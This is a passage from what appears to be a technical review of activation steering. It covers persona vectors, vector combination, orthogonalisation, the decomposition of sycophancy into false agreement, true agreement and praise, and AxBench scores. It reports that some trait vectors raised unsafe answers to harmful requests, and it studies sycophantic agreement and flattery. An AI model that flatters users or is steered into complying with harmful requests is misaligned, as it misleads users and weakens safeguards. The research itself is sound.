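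In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues held the vector for being outgoing at strength 1 and varied the vector for compassion from −1 to 2. Each unit of the compassion vector changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6, which they take as evidence that the two are causally independent. However, the model already scored 91 for agreeableness before any push toward compassion, so the vector had little room to raise the score and more room to lower it. In a separate test, the compassion vector alone at strength −1 had lowered compassion by 19 points. With the outgoing vector also active, the same push lowered agreeableness by only 5.7. Scores from the two tests agree to within about a point at the other three strengths, so it seems unlikely that a difference in scoring explains this. The outgoing vector may have partly blocked the push away from compassion.

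When a model already scores high on a trait, steering has little room to raise it, so expressing a side effect as a percentage of the main effect can be misleading. The dependability vector raised dependability only from 93.5 to 93.7 at strength 1, and almost any side effect would be large compared with 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in many more traits. They call a trait natural when the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both of their models. Steering toward a natural trait can even lower its score. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the humour vector at full strength reduced the average humour score by 27 points.

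Personality vectors also affect behaviour that isn't part of personality. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at strength 1 and gave it AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Without steering, the model answered 25.3% of the requests unsafely. The vectors for inventiveness and carelessness raised this to 29.8% and 29.1%, while those for consistency and nervousness lowered it to 20.5% and 21.1%. The differences are four or five points and come from a single model, but a user who wants a more inventive assistant might not expect it to become easier to misuse.

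The evidence that steering reduces a model's abilities is weaker. Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B toward high and low levels of each trait and tested it on two benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, never changed by more than 2.2 points. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, fell from 84% to 78% when they steered toward high extraversion or low openness. They report using 500 ARC questions, but every ARC score in their table is an even whole number, as it would be on a test of 50 questions. If they did use 50, the six-point drop amounts to only three fewer correct answers.

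### Adding two vectors at once

If a vector brings an unwanted trait, one remedy is to add a second vector that reduces that trait. This works only if the two vectors' effects add together. Feng and colleagues' experiment with inventiveness and nervousness suggests that they do, but it tested only one pair of traits, at moderate strength.

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they added both vectors at layer 20, each at strength 2.5, the highest they used, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

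Only 64 of the 171 pairs were constructive. Another 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive. The outcome depended heavily on whether the model already showed the traits without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait steerable if it starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 with steering:

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
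| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Similar traits did not reliably reinforce each other. The destructive pairs included evil with sarcastic and angry with evil, which a person might expect to go together. Vectors in destructive pairs had a higher mean cosine similarity (0.24) than those in constructive pairs (0.13) or dominant pairs (−0.02). Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is useful but insufficient for predicting what a combination will do.

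Some of these failures may have little to do with the traits, because adding two vectors at full strength changes the model's activations more than adding one. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is 1.4 times as long as either, and at a cosine of 0.24 it is almost 1.6 times as long. A change that large might ruin the answers whatever the vectors represent, which would also explain why pairs with similar vectors did worse. Testing this would require adding random vectors of the same length, and Zeng and colleagues list the lack of such controls among their study's limitations.

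The high success rate of natural traits is also hard to interpret, since a trait that the model shows without steering can persist in a combination simply because the second vector failed to suppress it. All three pairs of natural traits counted as constructive, but the model would probably have shown both traits in each pair without any vectors.

The audit shows that correcting one persona vector with another is risky at high strengths. Feng and colleagues found that the effects of two vectors added together neatly, but their vectors barely overlap and were applied at less than half the strength. Because the audit measures how two vectors interact, it doesn't show how much a single vector affects other behaviour.

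### Removing the shared part

Another remedy is to change the vector before using it. Orthogonalisation removes from one vector the part that it shares with another, so that the result is at right angles to the second vector. If v is the vector to clean and u is the unwanted direction, with length one, the formula is:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

The product v · u measures how much of u is in v, as in the earlier example of reading a concept from an activation. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, so v · u equals their cosine, 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times u from v leaves (0, 0.6), which has no component along u.

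The cleaned vector is only 0.6 times as long as the original. In general, its length is √(1 − c²) times the original length, where c is the cosine. The cleaned vector also points in a different direction from v. If v was the right direction for the target, adding the cleaned vector therefore moves the target by only 1 − c² times as much as before, or 0.36 times in this example.

| Cosine with the unwanted vector | Length left | Effect left along the original direction |
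|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The calmness and dependability vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so removing the dependability component from the calmness vector would leave less than half of the effect along the original direction. A higher α would make up for the loss, but would also amplify any unwanted components that nobody has identified.

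Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on what the shared part is. In the first example, v was 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Suppose we have a vector for tone alone, f₂. Removing it from v leaves 2f₁ + f₃, which moves the target exactly as far as before, and the cosine with the target rises from 0.82 to 0.89.

But a tone vector made from average differences is probably a mixture too. Suppose it includes some of the target and points along f₁ + 2f₂. Removing that direction from v leaves 1.2f₁ − 0.6f₂ + f₃. The target's coefficient drops from 2 to 1.2, and the tone coefficient becomes negative, which makes answers gloomier. The coefficient for answer length is still 1, nearly as large as the target's. The cosine with the target falls to 0.72, lower than before the removal. Orthogonalisation improves a vector only when the removed direction contains little besides the unwanted concept.

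It also removes only the directions that someone has supplied. To remove length from a persona vector, someone has to notice that the answers differ in length and build a vector for length. If several unwanted directions overlap, removing them one at a time can fail, because removing the second can bring back some of the first. The usual solution is to make the unwanted directions orthogonal to one another first. In Bhandari and colleagues' models, five traits lie almost entirely in three dimensions, so removing four of them from the fifth could leave very little to steer with.

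Bhandari and colleagues' own method instead projects each trait's direction onto the components that the traits share and discards the rest as probable noise. This may make steering toward a broad trait steadier, but it doesn't make the traits' directions orthogonal. It may also discard what is specific to one trait, which matters most for a narrow vector.

The size of the cosine is a poor guide to when orthogonalisation is worthwhile. As the cosine rises, there is more of the side effect to remove, but more of the intended effect is lost too, and at high cosines that loss is severe. Nervousness and carelessness have a cosine of 0.60, so separating them would remove about a third of the effect along the original direction to eliminate a side effect that Feng and colleagues measured at 18 to 24% of the main one. It makes sense to steer with the original vector first, measure the side effect,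 and orthogonalise only if it is too large to tolerate. The behaviour then needs measuring again, since two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers.

### When a broad vector is good enough

A broad vector is a reasonable choice when the target is an overall impression. Feng and colleagues built a system that reads a conversation, chooses a strength for each of the five traits and adds the combined vector before the model replies. In one scenario, the owner of a food truck has a long queue and no time to prepare for the next day when somebody invites him to join a local association. He is supposed to sound overwhelmed, but the system had no vector for that, so it lowered conscientiousness. The unsteered model wrote a composed reply that weighed the benefits of joining. The steered model wrote that he was just trying to keep his head above water and that it was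 tough to commit right now.

Across 800 such scenarios and six models, a language model rated the steered reply better 73% to 91% of the time. On depth and relevance alone, steered replies won 48% to 61% of comparisons, so the gain came almost entirely from fitting the character better. That is enough for role-play, where a side effect such as a more scattered manner may even suit a man who is short of time. But the same vector would be a bad choice for a booking assistant that needs to sound informal and still get every date right.

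The same system barely changed accuracy on MMLU, but it set steering strengths close to zero on those questions, so the result is weak evidence that strong vectors are safe.

Reusing existing vectors also saves time. Making a persona vector can take minutes, but finding a good layer and strength for it takes much longer. For Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues' full search over five layers and six strengths took about ten hours per trait on one high-end graphics processor. A developer with ten tested trait vectors can try mixtures of them much faster than tuning a new vector for each request. Zeng and colleagues also suggest scoring the unsteered model on the trait first. If it scores 70 or more, they skip the search because a vector would probably add little. This check gave the same label as the full search for 49 of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B.

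A broad vector is a poor choice when it changes behavior the developer wants to keep, such as agreeing with users who are right. An 18% side effect is minor if it is harmless, but a much smaller one can be unacceptable if it makes the model comply with dangerous requests.

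## Splitting sycophancy into separately steerable behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether steering can change one part of sycophancy and leave the rest alone. They built separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise, then steered with each vector and measured how much the other two behaviours changed. They then repeated the steering after removing whatever directions the vectors shared. Other researchers could apply this procedure to any broad behaviour whose parts they can label reliably.

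### Defining the parts

Whether an agreement is sycophantic depends on the user's claim, the model's answer and the truth. If a user proposes an answer to 18 − 12 and asks what the model thinks, a reply of 5 or 6 falls into one of four groups:

| User's claim | Model answers 5 | Model answers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 5 | False agreement | Correct disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | Incorrect disagreement | True agreement |

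Vennemeyer and colleagues call the two kinds of agreement sycophantic and genuine. Any of the four replies can also include praise, so the researchers varied praise separately from agreement to keep it out of the agreement vectors.

Praise is harder to define because whether a compliment is deserved is not a factual question. The researchers had the user claim to be a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so any praise for solving 18 − 12 would be excessive. They also included remarks that only resemble praise, such as "That's a passable question", so that the vector would not respond to every comment about the user.

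A model that says 18 − 12 is 5 may be bad at arithmetic rather than sycophantic. To exclude such cases, the researchers first asked each question without a user's claim. They kept it only if the model gave the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer and answered correctly in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies. Eight more datasets covered cities, Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers and general claims.

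The same grid would work for refusals. A request can be harmful or harmless, the model can refuse or comply, and the reply can include an apology or not. A trait such as humour would be harder to split this way, because there is no outside fact, such as whether a request is harmful, to separate its parts.

### One direction for each part

The replies in these datasets come from templates, not from the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded the model's activation at the final token of each reply and computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at every layer. The choice of token mattered a great deal. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, final-token vectors from the arithmetic data and from the general claims had a cosine of 0.68, but vectors taken two tokens earlier had a cosine of −0.12, so the two datasets did not share a direction at that position.

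The study measured how well each vector detects its behaviour using AUROC, the probability that a random reply with the behaviour scores higher than a random reply without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Qwen3-30B, the study's main model, the agreement vectors reached 0.6 to 0.8 at layers 5 to 15 and more than 0.97 at layers 20 to 30. The praise vector worked well by layer 8.

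In the early layers of LLaMA-3.3-70B, the activations distinguish agreement from disagreement but contain little information about whether the user was right. The vectors there recognised 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements, but they labelled 4,213 of 10,000 false agreements as true and 5,072 of 10,000 true agreements as false. In the late layers, the vectors classified more than 92% of both kinds of agreement correctly.

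The angles between the vectors changed in a similar way. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for false and true agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

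The directions for the two kinds of agreement can share a large component even when their cosine is near zero. Suppose each direction has one component for agreement in general and another for whether the claim is false. In an early layer the directions might be (10, 0.7) and (10, −0.7), which gives a cosine of 0.99. In a later layer that holds more information about truth, they might be (10, 9.3) and (10, −9.3), which gives 0.07. The shared agreement component is 10 in both layers. A vector for false agreement could therefore still push the model to agree with everything.

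### Steering with each direction

Two vectors at nearly right angles can also have similar effects on behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ready-made vectors for critical roles such as sceptic and judge, which were not built from examples of sycophancy. Every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with a purpose-built sycophancy vector. Yet on average the critical roles reduced the model's preference for the user's opinion 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

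To test independence directly, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered at each layer in turn and measured how far all three behaviours moved, in percentage points. The larger of the two unintended changes is the spillover. They compare it with the change in the target using a selectivity ratio:

selectivity ratio = change in target / max(1 point, largest spillover)

If the target moves by 12 points and the largest spillover is 3, the ratio is 4. The one-point minimum stops the ratio from becoming enormous when there is almost no spillover, so a 12-point change with a spillover of 0.1 scores 12 instead of 120. The paper also reports a selective fraction, which is the share of layers where the target moves by at least 3 points and the selectivity ratio is at least 3.

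| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target | Largest spillover | Selective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | True agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
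| LLaMA-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | True agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 0.63 |

The changes are averages over all layers, including the many where steering does little. Steering Qwen3-30B toward false agreement changed the target behaviour 16 times as much as any other. Praise in LLaMA-3.1-8B is a weaker case, because the main shift was 38.75 points and the spillover was 7.89, about a fifth as large. Choosing a vector by selective fraction alone would still favour this one, which has the highest selective fraction in the table but also the largest side effect, because the measure allows any spillover up to a third of the main effect.

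The small spillovers between the two kinds of agreement are weaker evidence of selective steering than they appear. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with all of those and almost none of the false ones. A vector that made the model agree with everything would therefore have looked selective, because it would have raised false agreement while true agreement was already at its maximum. The researchers steered true agreement downward, but a general push to disagree would also have looked selective, because false agreement was already near zero and had almost no room to fall.

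The experiment does count against another explanation, that the false-agreement vector just makes the model say false things. Such a vector would also have made the model contradict users who were right, but true agreement barely changed.

### Removing the other parts

As a consistency check, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed each behaviour from the activations and tested whether they could still detect the others. Orthogonalisation usually removes one direction, but they removed a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. For each behaviour they collected the vectors from all their datasets and converted them into perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix U. The cleaned activation is:

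h̃ = h − UUᵀh

The product UUᵀh is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Removing the false-agreement subspace reduced detection of false agreement to chance, with an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.55. Removing the praise subspace did not affect detection of false agreement. Removing the true-agreement subspace weakened it only in about the first ten layers, where the two kinds of agreement still share a signal. Results were similar in four more models.

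They then steered Qwen3-30B again after removing the subspaces of the two untargeted behaviours. Steering remained selective, so each vector contains something that the other two lack. This doesn't show whether the false-agreement vector also promotes agreement in general. For example, removing the direction of (10, −9.3) from (10, 9.3) leaves about (9.3, 10), with the agreement component almost intact. The real subspaces combine vectors from several datasets and may remove more, but the procedure removes little from directions that are already close to perpendicular. The steering test also used the same data, in which true agreement could not rise.

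### Tests on harder questions and longer conversations

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides a better test of the two agreement vectors. In the version Vennemeyer and colleagues used, a user might ask what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggest a secret military base. They did not limit the questions to ones the model could answer, so it may sometimes have agreed because it didn't know the answer. They steered Qwen3-30B at layer 46 with a strength of 32, compared with 4 in their main experiment, and scored 2,451 answers.

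| Vector | Strength | False agreement | True agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| False agreement | −32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| False agreement | +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| True agreement | −32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| True agreement | +32 | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Here true agreement could rise, since its own vector raised it by 2.9 points. The false-agreement vector raised false agreement by 2.9 points but true agreement by only 0.1. This is much better evidence that the vector does more than promote agreement, although the effects are small. The largest, a fall of 4.5 points, amounts to about 110 answers. The true-agreement vector was less selective, since at +32 it also raised false agreement by 0.9 points, almost a third of its main effect.

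Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity ratios of 4.5 for false agreement and 2.9 for true agreement. Both spillovers were below one point, so the formula counts them as one point and the ratios equal the changes in the target. Without that minimum, the ratios would be about 22 and 3, and the gap between the two vectors would be much bigger.

SYCON-Bench tests false agreement over several turns, with a user who builds on a false assumption and keeps pressing it. For this test the researchers made new vectors from labelled SYCON-Bench replies. The false-agreement vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, while the true-agreement vector made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. They describe this as a thirteenfold difference, but the ratio is large mainly because 0.02 is so small. The vectors also raised the average number of times the model changed its position by 0.14 and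 0.10 respectively, so their effects on this measure barely differed. Neither vector affected praise.

### Why one coarse vector still works

Vennemeyer and colleagues use a theorem to explain how earlier researchers could steer sycophancy with a single vector even if sycophancy's parts are separable. Nora Belrose published the theorem in 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, an AI research group. Suppose someone labels texts as sycophantic or not, and the label mixes praise with false agreement. A linear predictor estimates the label with a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The theorem shows that the mean difference has a positive dot product with the weights of every linear predictor that does better than a constant guess would. Adding the mean difference to an activation therefore raises the output of every such predictor.

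The proof is by contradiction. If the number were zero or negative, the predictor would on average score the sycophantic texts no higher than the others. Under the usual measures of error, it could then do no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the starting assumption.

For example, suppose praise has the direction (1, 0) and false agreement has the direction (0, 1). Half of the sycophantic texts contain only praise and have activations of (2, 0), and the other half contain only false agreement and have activations of (0, 2). The non-sycophantic texts have activations of (0, 0). The mean difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts is (1, 1), and adding it to an activation raises both components by 1.

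Belrose also proves that when we don't know which predictor matches the concept the model uses, the mean difference guarantees a larger increase in the worst case than any other direction of the same length. Any direction that departs from the mean difference has a component perpendicular to it, and some predictor that meets the condition will give that component a large negative weight.

The theorem guarantees that a reading rises, but not that it rises by much or that the model's answers change. It also applies to anything else that helps predict the labels, including things the researcher doesn't want to change. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found such a side effect in Llama-3-8B. He steered with the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones, and tested two opposite statements on each topic, such as "The Earth is flat"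 and "The Earth is round". On topics where the unsteered model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements also fell, by 14% on one measure and 20% on another. With a more neutral prompt that didn't present the model as a friend in casual conversation, agreement with correct statements fell from 100% to 70% even at half the steering strength.

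Buchan also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in different subspaces, while the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. He concludes that the model represents the distinction, but that steering with this vector cannot make use of it. However, his sycophantic examples concerned pets, seasons and drinks, while his factual ones concerned topics such as vaccines and the moon landing, so the subspaces may differ partly because the topics do. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing the same questions with true and false claims.

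Kelkar and colleagues saw no comparable damage from their purpose-built sycophancy vector. The steered Qwen model stated the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims. Their test was smaller, and it was also easier to pass because a reply can state the correct fact without endorsing the user's statement.

### How far the results reach

The evidence on praise is narrower than the evidence on agreement. To measure praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete "Assistant: you are ..." with an adjective. A trained classifier then labelled the adjective negative, neutral or positive. Their appendix describes the praise score as the average of these labels, scored −1, 0 and 1, not the share of answers that contain praise. A one-point change in praise may therefore not be equivalent to a one-point change in agreement, which makes the selectivity ratios for praise hard to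 interpret. A vector for positive language in general might also do well on this test.

When they ran these experiments, they knew of no natural benchmark for praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) has since partly filled the gap with a measure that estimates how much praise a reply contains and subtracts the amount the user's contribution warrants, given the user's expected ability. The measure's scores separated excessive from acceptable praise with an AUROC of 0.92 against the researchers' own labels and 0.84 against labels from two experienced schoolteachers. The users and their remarks are still synthetic, but the replies come from models answering freely. Most praise in those replies was for the user's work, as in "That's a strong argument", rather than for the user as a person. The adjective test measures only praise for the person, so the praise vector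 may have less effect on the compliments users receive than the test suggests.

Sycophancy also includes behaviours that the experiments left out, such as emotional validation and accepting a user's framing of a question. Some sycophantic behaviours may not have a usable direction in every model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports none for abandoning a correct answer under pushback, though Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, found such a direction in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

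### Sycophancy as a sum of personality traits

Vennemeyer and colleagues divide sycophancy by what the reply does. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed dividing it by the traits that might produce it. They use HEXACO, a personality model with six broad traits and 24 narrower ones, and suggest building each kind of sycophancy by adding and subtracting trait vectors. One recipe for deferential agreement is:

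v = v(flexibility) + v(sentimentality) − v(inquisitiveness)

Another recipe, expected to produce strategic flattery, adds social self-esteem to patience and subtracts modesty. If this worked, a developer could weaken one kind of sycophancy by adjusting the traits behind it.

Jain and colleagues had not yet tested this in their 2025 paper. They computed vectors for the six broad traits and for sycophancy in four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. They still planned to make vectors for the narrower traits and steer with the combinations. The sycophancy vector aligned most closely with extraversion and hardly at all with conscientiousness. This makes one of their examples look less promising, because it approximates sycophancy as agreeableness minus conscientiousness. Combining vectors may also fail, as it did for most of the pairs of trait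 vectors that Zeng and colleagues added together, and these recipes combine three.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, a follow-up that came closer to a test, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote three trait recipes into system prompts for a Gemma 2 model: one for agreeing out of warmth, one for seeking approval and one for avoiding conflict. They ran the prompts on 948 situations that put social pressure on the model. From layer 14 onward, linear classifiers identified the recipe perfectly from the model's activations. Adding directions taken from these activations to runs without the system prompts recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for seeking approval and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for avoiding conflict.

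These directions come from prompts that describe a combination of traits, not from sums of separate trait vectors, so the 2025 proposal remains untested. The three kinds of sycophancy also shared a dominant direction and produced similar answers. A language model that read only the answers identified the right recipe 58% of the time overall, but only 19% for avoiding conflict. Even with a separate vector for each motive, a developer would struggle to tell from the model's answers whether steering had changed the intended one.

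## Scoring a steered model

To show that steering changed only the intended concept, a researcher needs evidence that the concept appears in the answers, that the answers still do what the user asked, that the text is fluent, and that related concepts were not affected. AxBench, which many later papers use to compare steering methods, measures the first three but not the effect on related concepts.

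### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods across hundreds of concepts instead of a few hand-picked ones. They took the concepts from existing labels that briefly describe what each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature seems to respond to. The labels cover ordinary text, code and mathematics. The researchers tested two layers each of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and drew 500 concepts for each layer. Every concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

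Each steered model answered ten everyday instructions per concept, writing up to 128 tokens per answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. If the concept is baseball, an answer that mentions it only in passing might get 1 for concept presence. An answer that ignores the user's question gets 0 for relevance.

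Most methods need a steering strength, and the best strength differs between concepts. The researchers tried a range of strengths on five of the ten instructions, kept the one with the best score, and reported its results on the other five. If they had chosen and tested the strength on the same instructions, a few lucky answers could have inflated the reported score. Five instructions are still a small sample for choosing a strength. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used 20 instructions and repeated the split into tuning and test sets ten times to reduce the noise.

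The prompting baseline has no strength to tune. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells the model to work the concept into its answers, and the user's instruction comes after this prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its own prompts, made this way, averaged 93 tokens. They scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 in the original experiment, so the prompting result seems easy to reproduce.

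### What the harmonic mean rewards

AxBench combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, as SteerEval does. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets:

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

A single zero still makes the combined score zero, so only five results are possible:

| The three scores, in any order | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
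| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Any zero | 0 |

Each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so a low average limits how many answers could have scored above 0. If a method averages 0.2, at most 20% of its answers scored above 0.

Each answer's scores have to be combined before averaging across answers. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the concept but are gibberish, scoring 2, 2 and 0 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the other half are fluent but never mention it, scoring 0, 2 and 2. The averages are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though every answer failed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's scores before averaging, which correctly gives zero.

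The harmonic mean still lets a method trade some quality for more of the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores under a stricter rule that counts a result only if its fluency and relevance ratings reach a minimum. The ranking of the methods stayed the same at every minimum that left enough concepts to compare. Scores dropped sharply when the minimum exceeded 1.2 out of 2, most of all for the methods that steered most strongly. Some scores rose again at 1.5, but only because the concepts those methods handled badly had dropped out. At 1.7, no concept met the standard for every method.

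### The 2025 results

These are average steering scores over the two layers of each model, out of a maximum of 2:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns a small adjustment to the model's activations without changing its weights. ReFT-r1 learns one steering vector per concept. The SAE score comes from steering with the feature whose label supplied the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this score understates what SAEs can do, though their improved version also scores lower than prompting.

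Difference-in-means averaged 0.239, so at least 76% of its answers must have received a zero on some criterion. Prompting was also unreliable. If its successful answers averaged 1.5, about 40% of its answers failed.

Prompting benefited much more from the larger model. Its average rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24 and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The two models were tested on different lists of concepts, and two sizes don't establish a trend. But larger models generally follow instructions better, so the gap could be even wider on today's much larger models.

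Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing prompting with steering can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts but not to respond to steering vectors. That matters to someone using AxBench to study how models represent concepts, but a developer who only wants answers about baseball has no reason to adjust for prompting's advantage.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

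Several newer methods that do more than add one fixed vector outperform prompting on AxBench. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the user's prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained interventions called PSR to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes to the activations. PSR adjusts the steering strength at every token, and its best version steers at every layer. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced FLAS in *Beyond Steering Vector*. FLAS moves each activation in three small steps, and a trained network computes a new direction before each one. This network has 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma model.

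Fixed vectors have improved as well. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, developed RePS, the method that produced some exact markers in SteerEval. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a fixed vector to imitate prompting. The table gives scores for the concepts from layer 20 of each model:

| Method | What it adds | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
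| Prompting | Text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference-in-means | One fixed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS | One fixed vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompting | One fixed vector | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | A vector made for each prompt | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at every layer | A varying amount at each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | Three steps at each token | 1.025 | 1.185 |

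HyperSteer scores only slightly higher than prompting on the two layers in the table, averaging 0.917 to prompting's 0.903. The public leaderboard makes the gap look larger because it lists prompting at 0.894, an average that isn't limited to those two layers.

HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on the concepts in this table, although the test instructions were new. On concepts absent from training, HyperSteer fell to 0.608 on the smaller model and 0.934 on the larger one, well below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091. FLAS still clearly beat prompting on the smaller model, scoring 1.015, but its score of 1.113 on the larger model was only 0.022 higher than prompting's. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for FLAS's score on the smaller model. If the uncertainty is similar on the larger one, FLAS's lead there could easily be due to chance.

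No fixed vector in the table beats prompting on AxBench, but one does at another layer. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, RePS scores 0.756 and prompting scores 0.698. But RePS loses to prompting at the other three layers, and by a wide margin at layer 31 of the larger model (0.624 against 1.072).

A higher total score may also hide a drop in one of its components. Heyman and Vandeputte broke down PSR's scores and found that it outscored prompting because its answers expressed the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the user's instruction.

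Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 19 activation-steering methods, including HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS, for a wide range of side effects. They measured the steered models' knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks, fluency and relevance. On both Gemma models, every method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall. For example, applying PSR at every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model raised the concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 after rescaling. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often still worked, but relevance and fluency fell further.

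That comparison depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues also tested every single-layer method at layer 20, which may not suit all of them. The comparison is still better evidence about the side effects of steering than an AxBench total, because a model can get worse at mathematics without becoming less fluent.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same concepts. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.641 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B in the original AxBench results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model, after retraining it and judging 64-token answers to different instructions. The paper warns that its numbers are not leaderboard scores. The 0.27 difference is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods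 in the table.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

AxBench also tests whether a method can recognise a concept in text. For a steering vector, the test measures the concept in each token's activation and takes the highest value in the text. Difference-in-means, the simplest method, steered poorly but detected concepts very well, with an average AUROC of 0.942, where guessing gives 0.5. SAE features reached 0.695.

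For example, suppose the target has the direction (1, 0), an unwanted change in tone has the direction (0, 1), and the vector is (1, 3). The test texts with the concept have activations of (2, 0), and those without it have (0, 0). The readings are 2 and 0, so the vector separates the texts perfectly. But adding the vector to an activation moves it three times as far in the tone direction as in the target direction. The problem didn't show up in detection because the test texts all had the same tone.

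A vector may also detect something that accompanies the concept but has little influence on what the model writes. Changing that part of the activation would then do little, even if it predicts the concept's presence well. And a vector can reduce sycophancy without resembling the sycophancy vector, as Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors did.

### Checking that a direction is real

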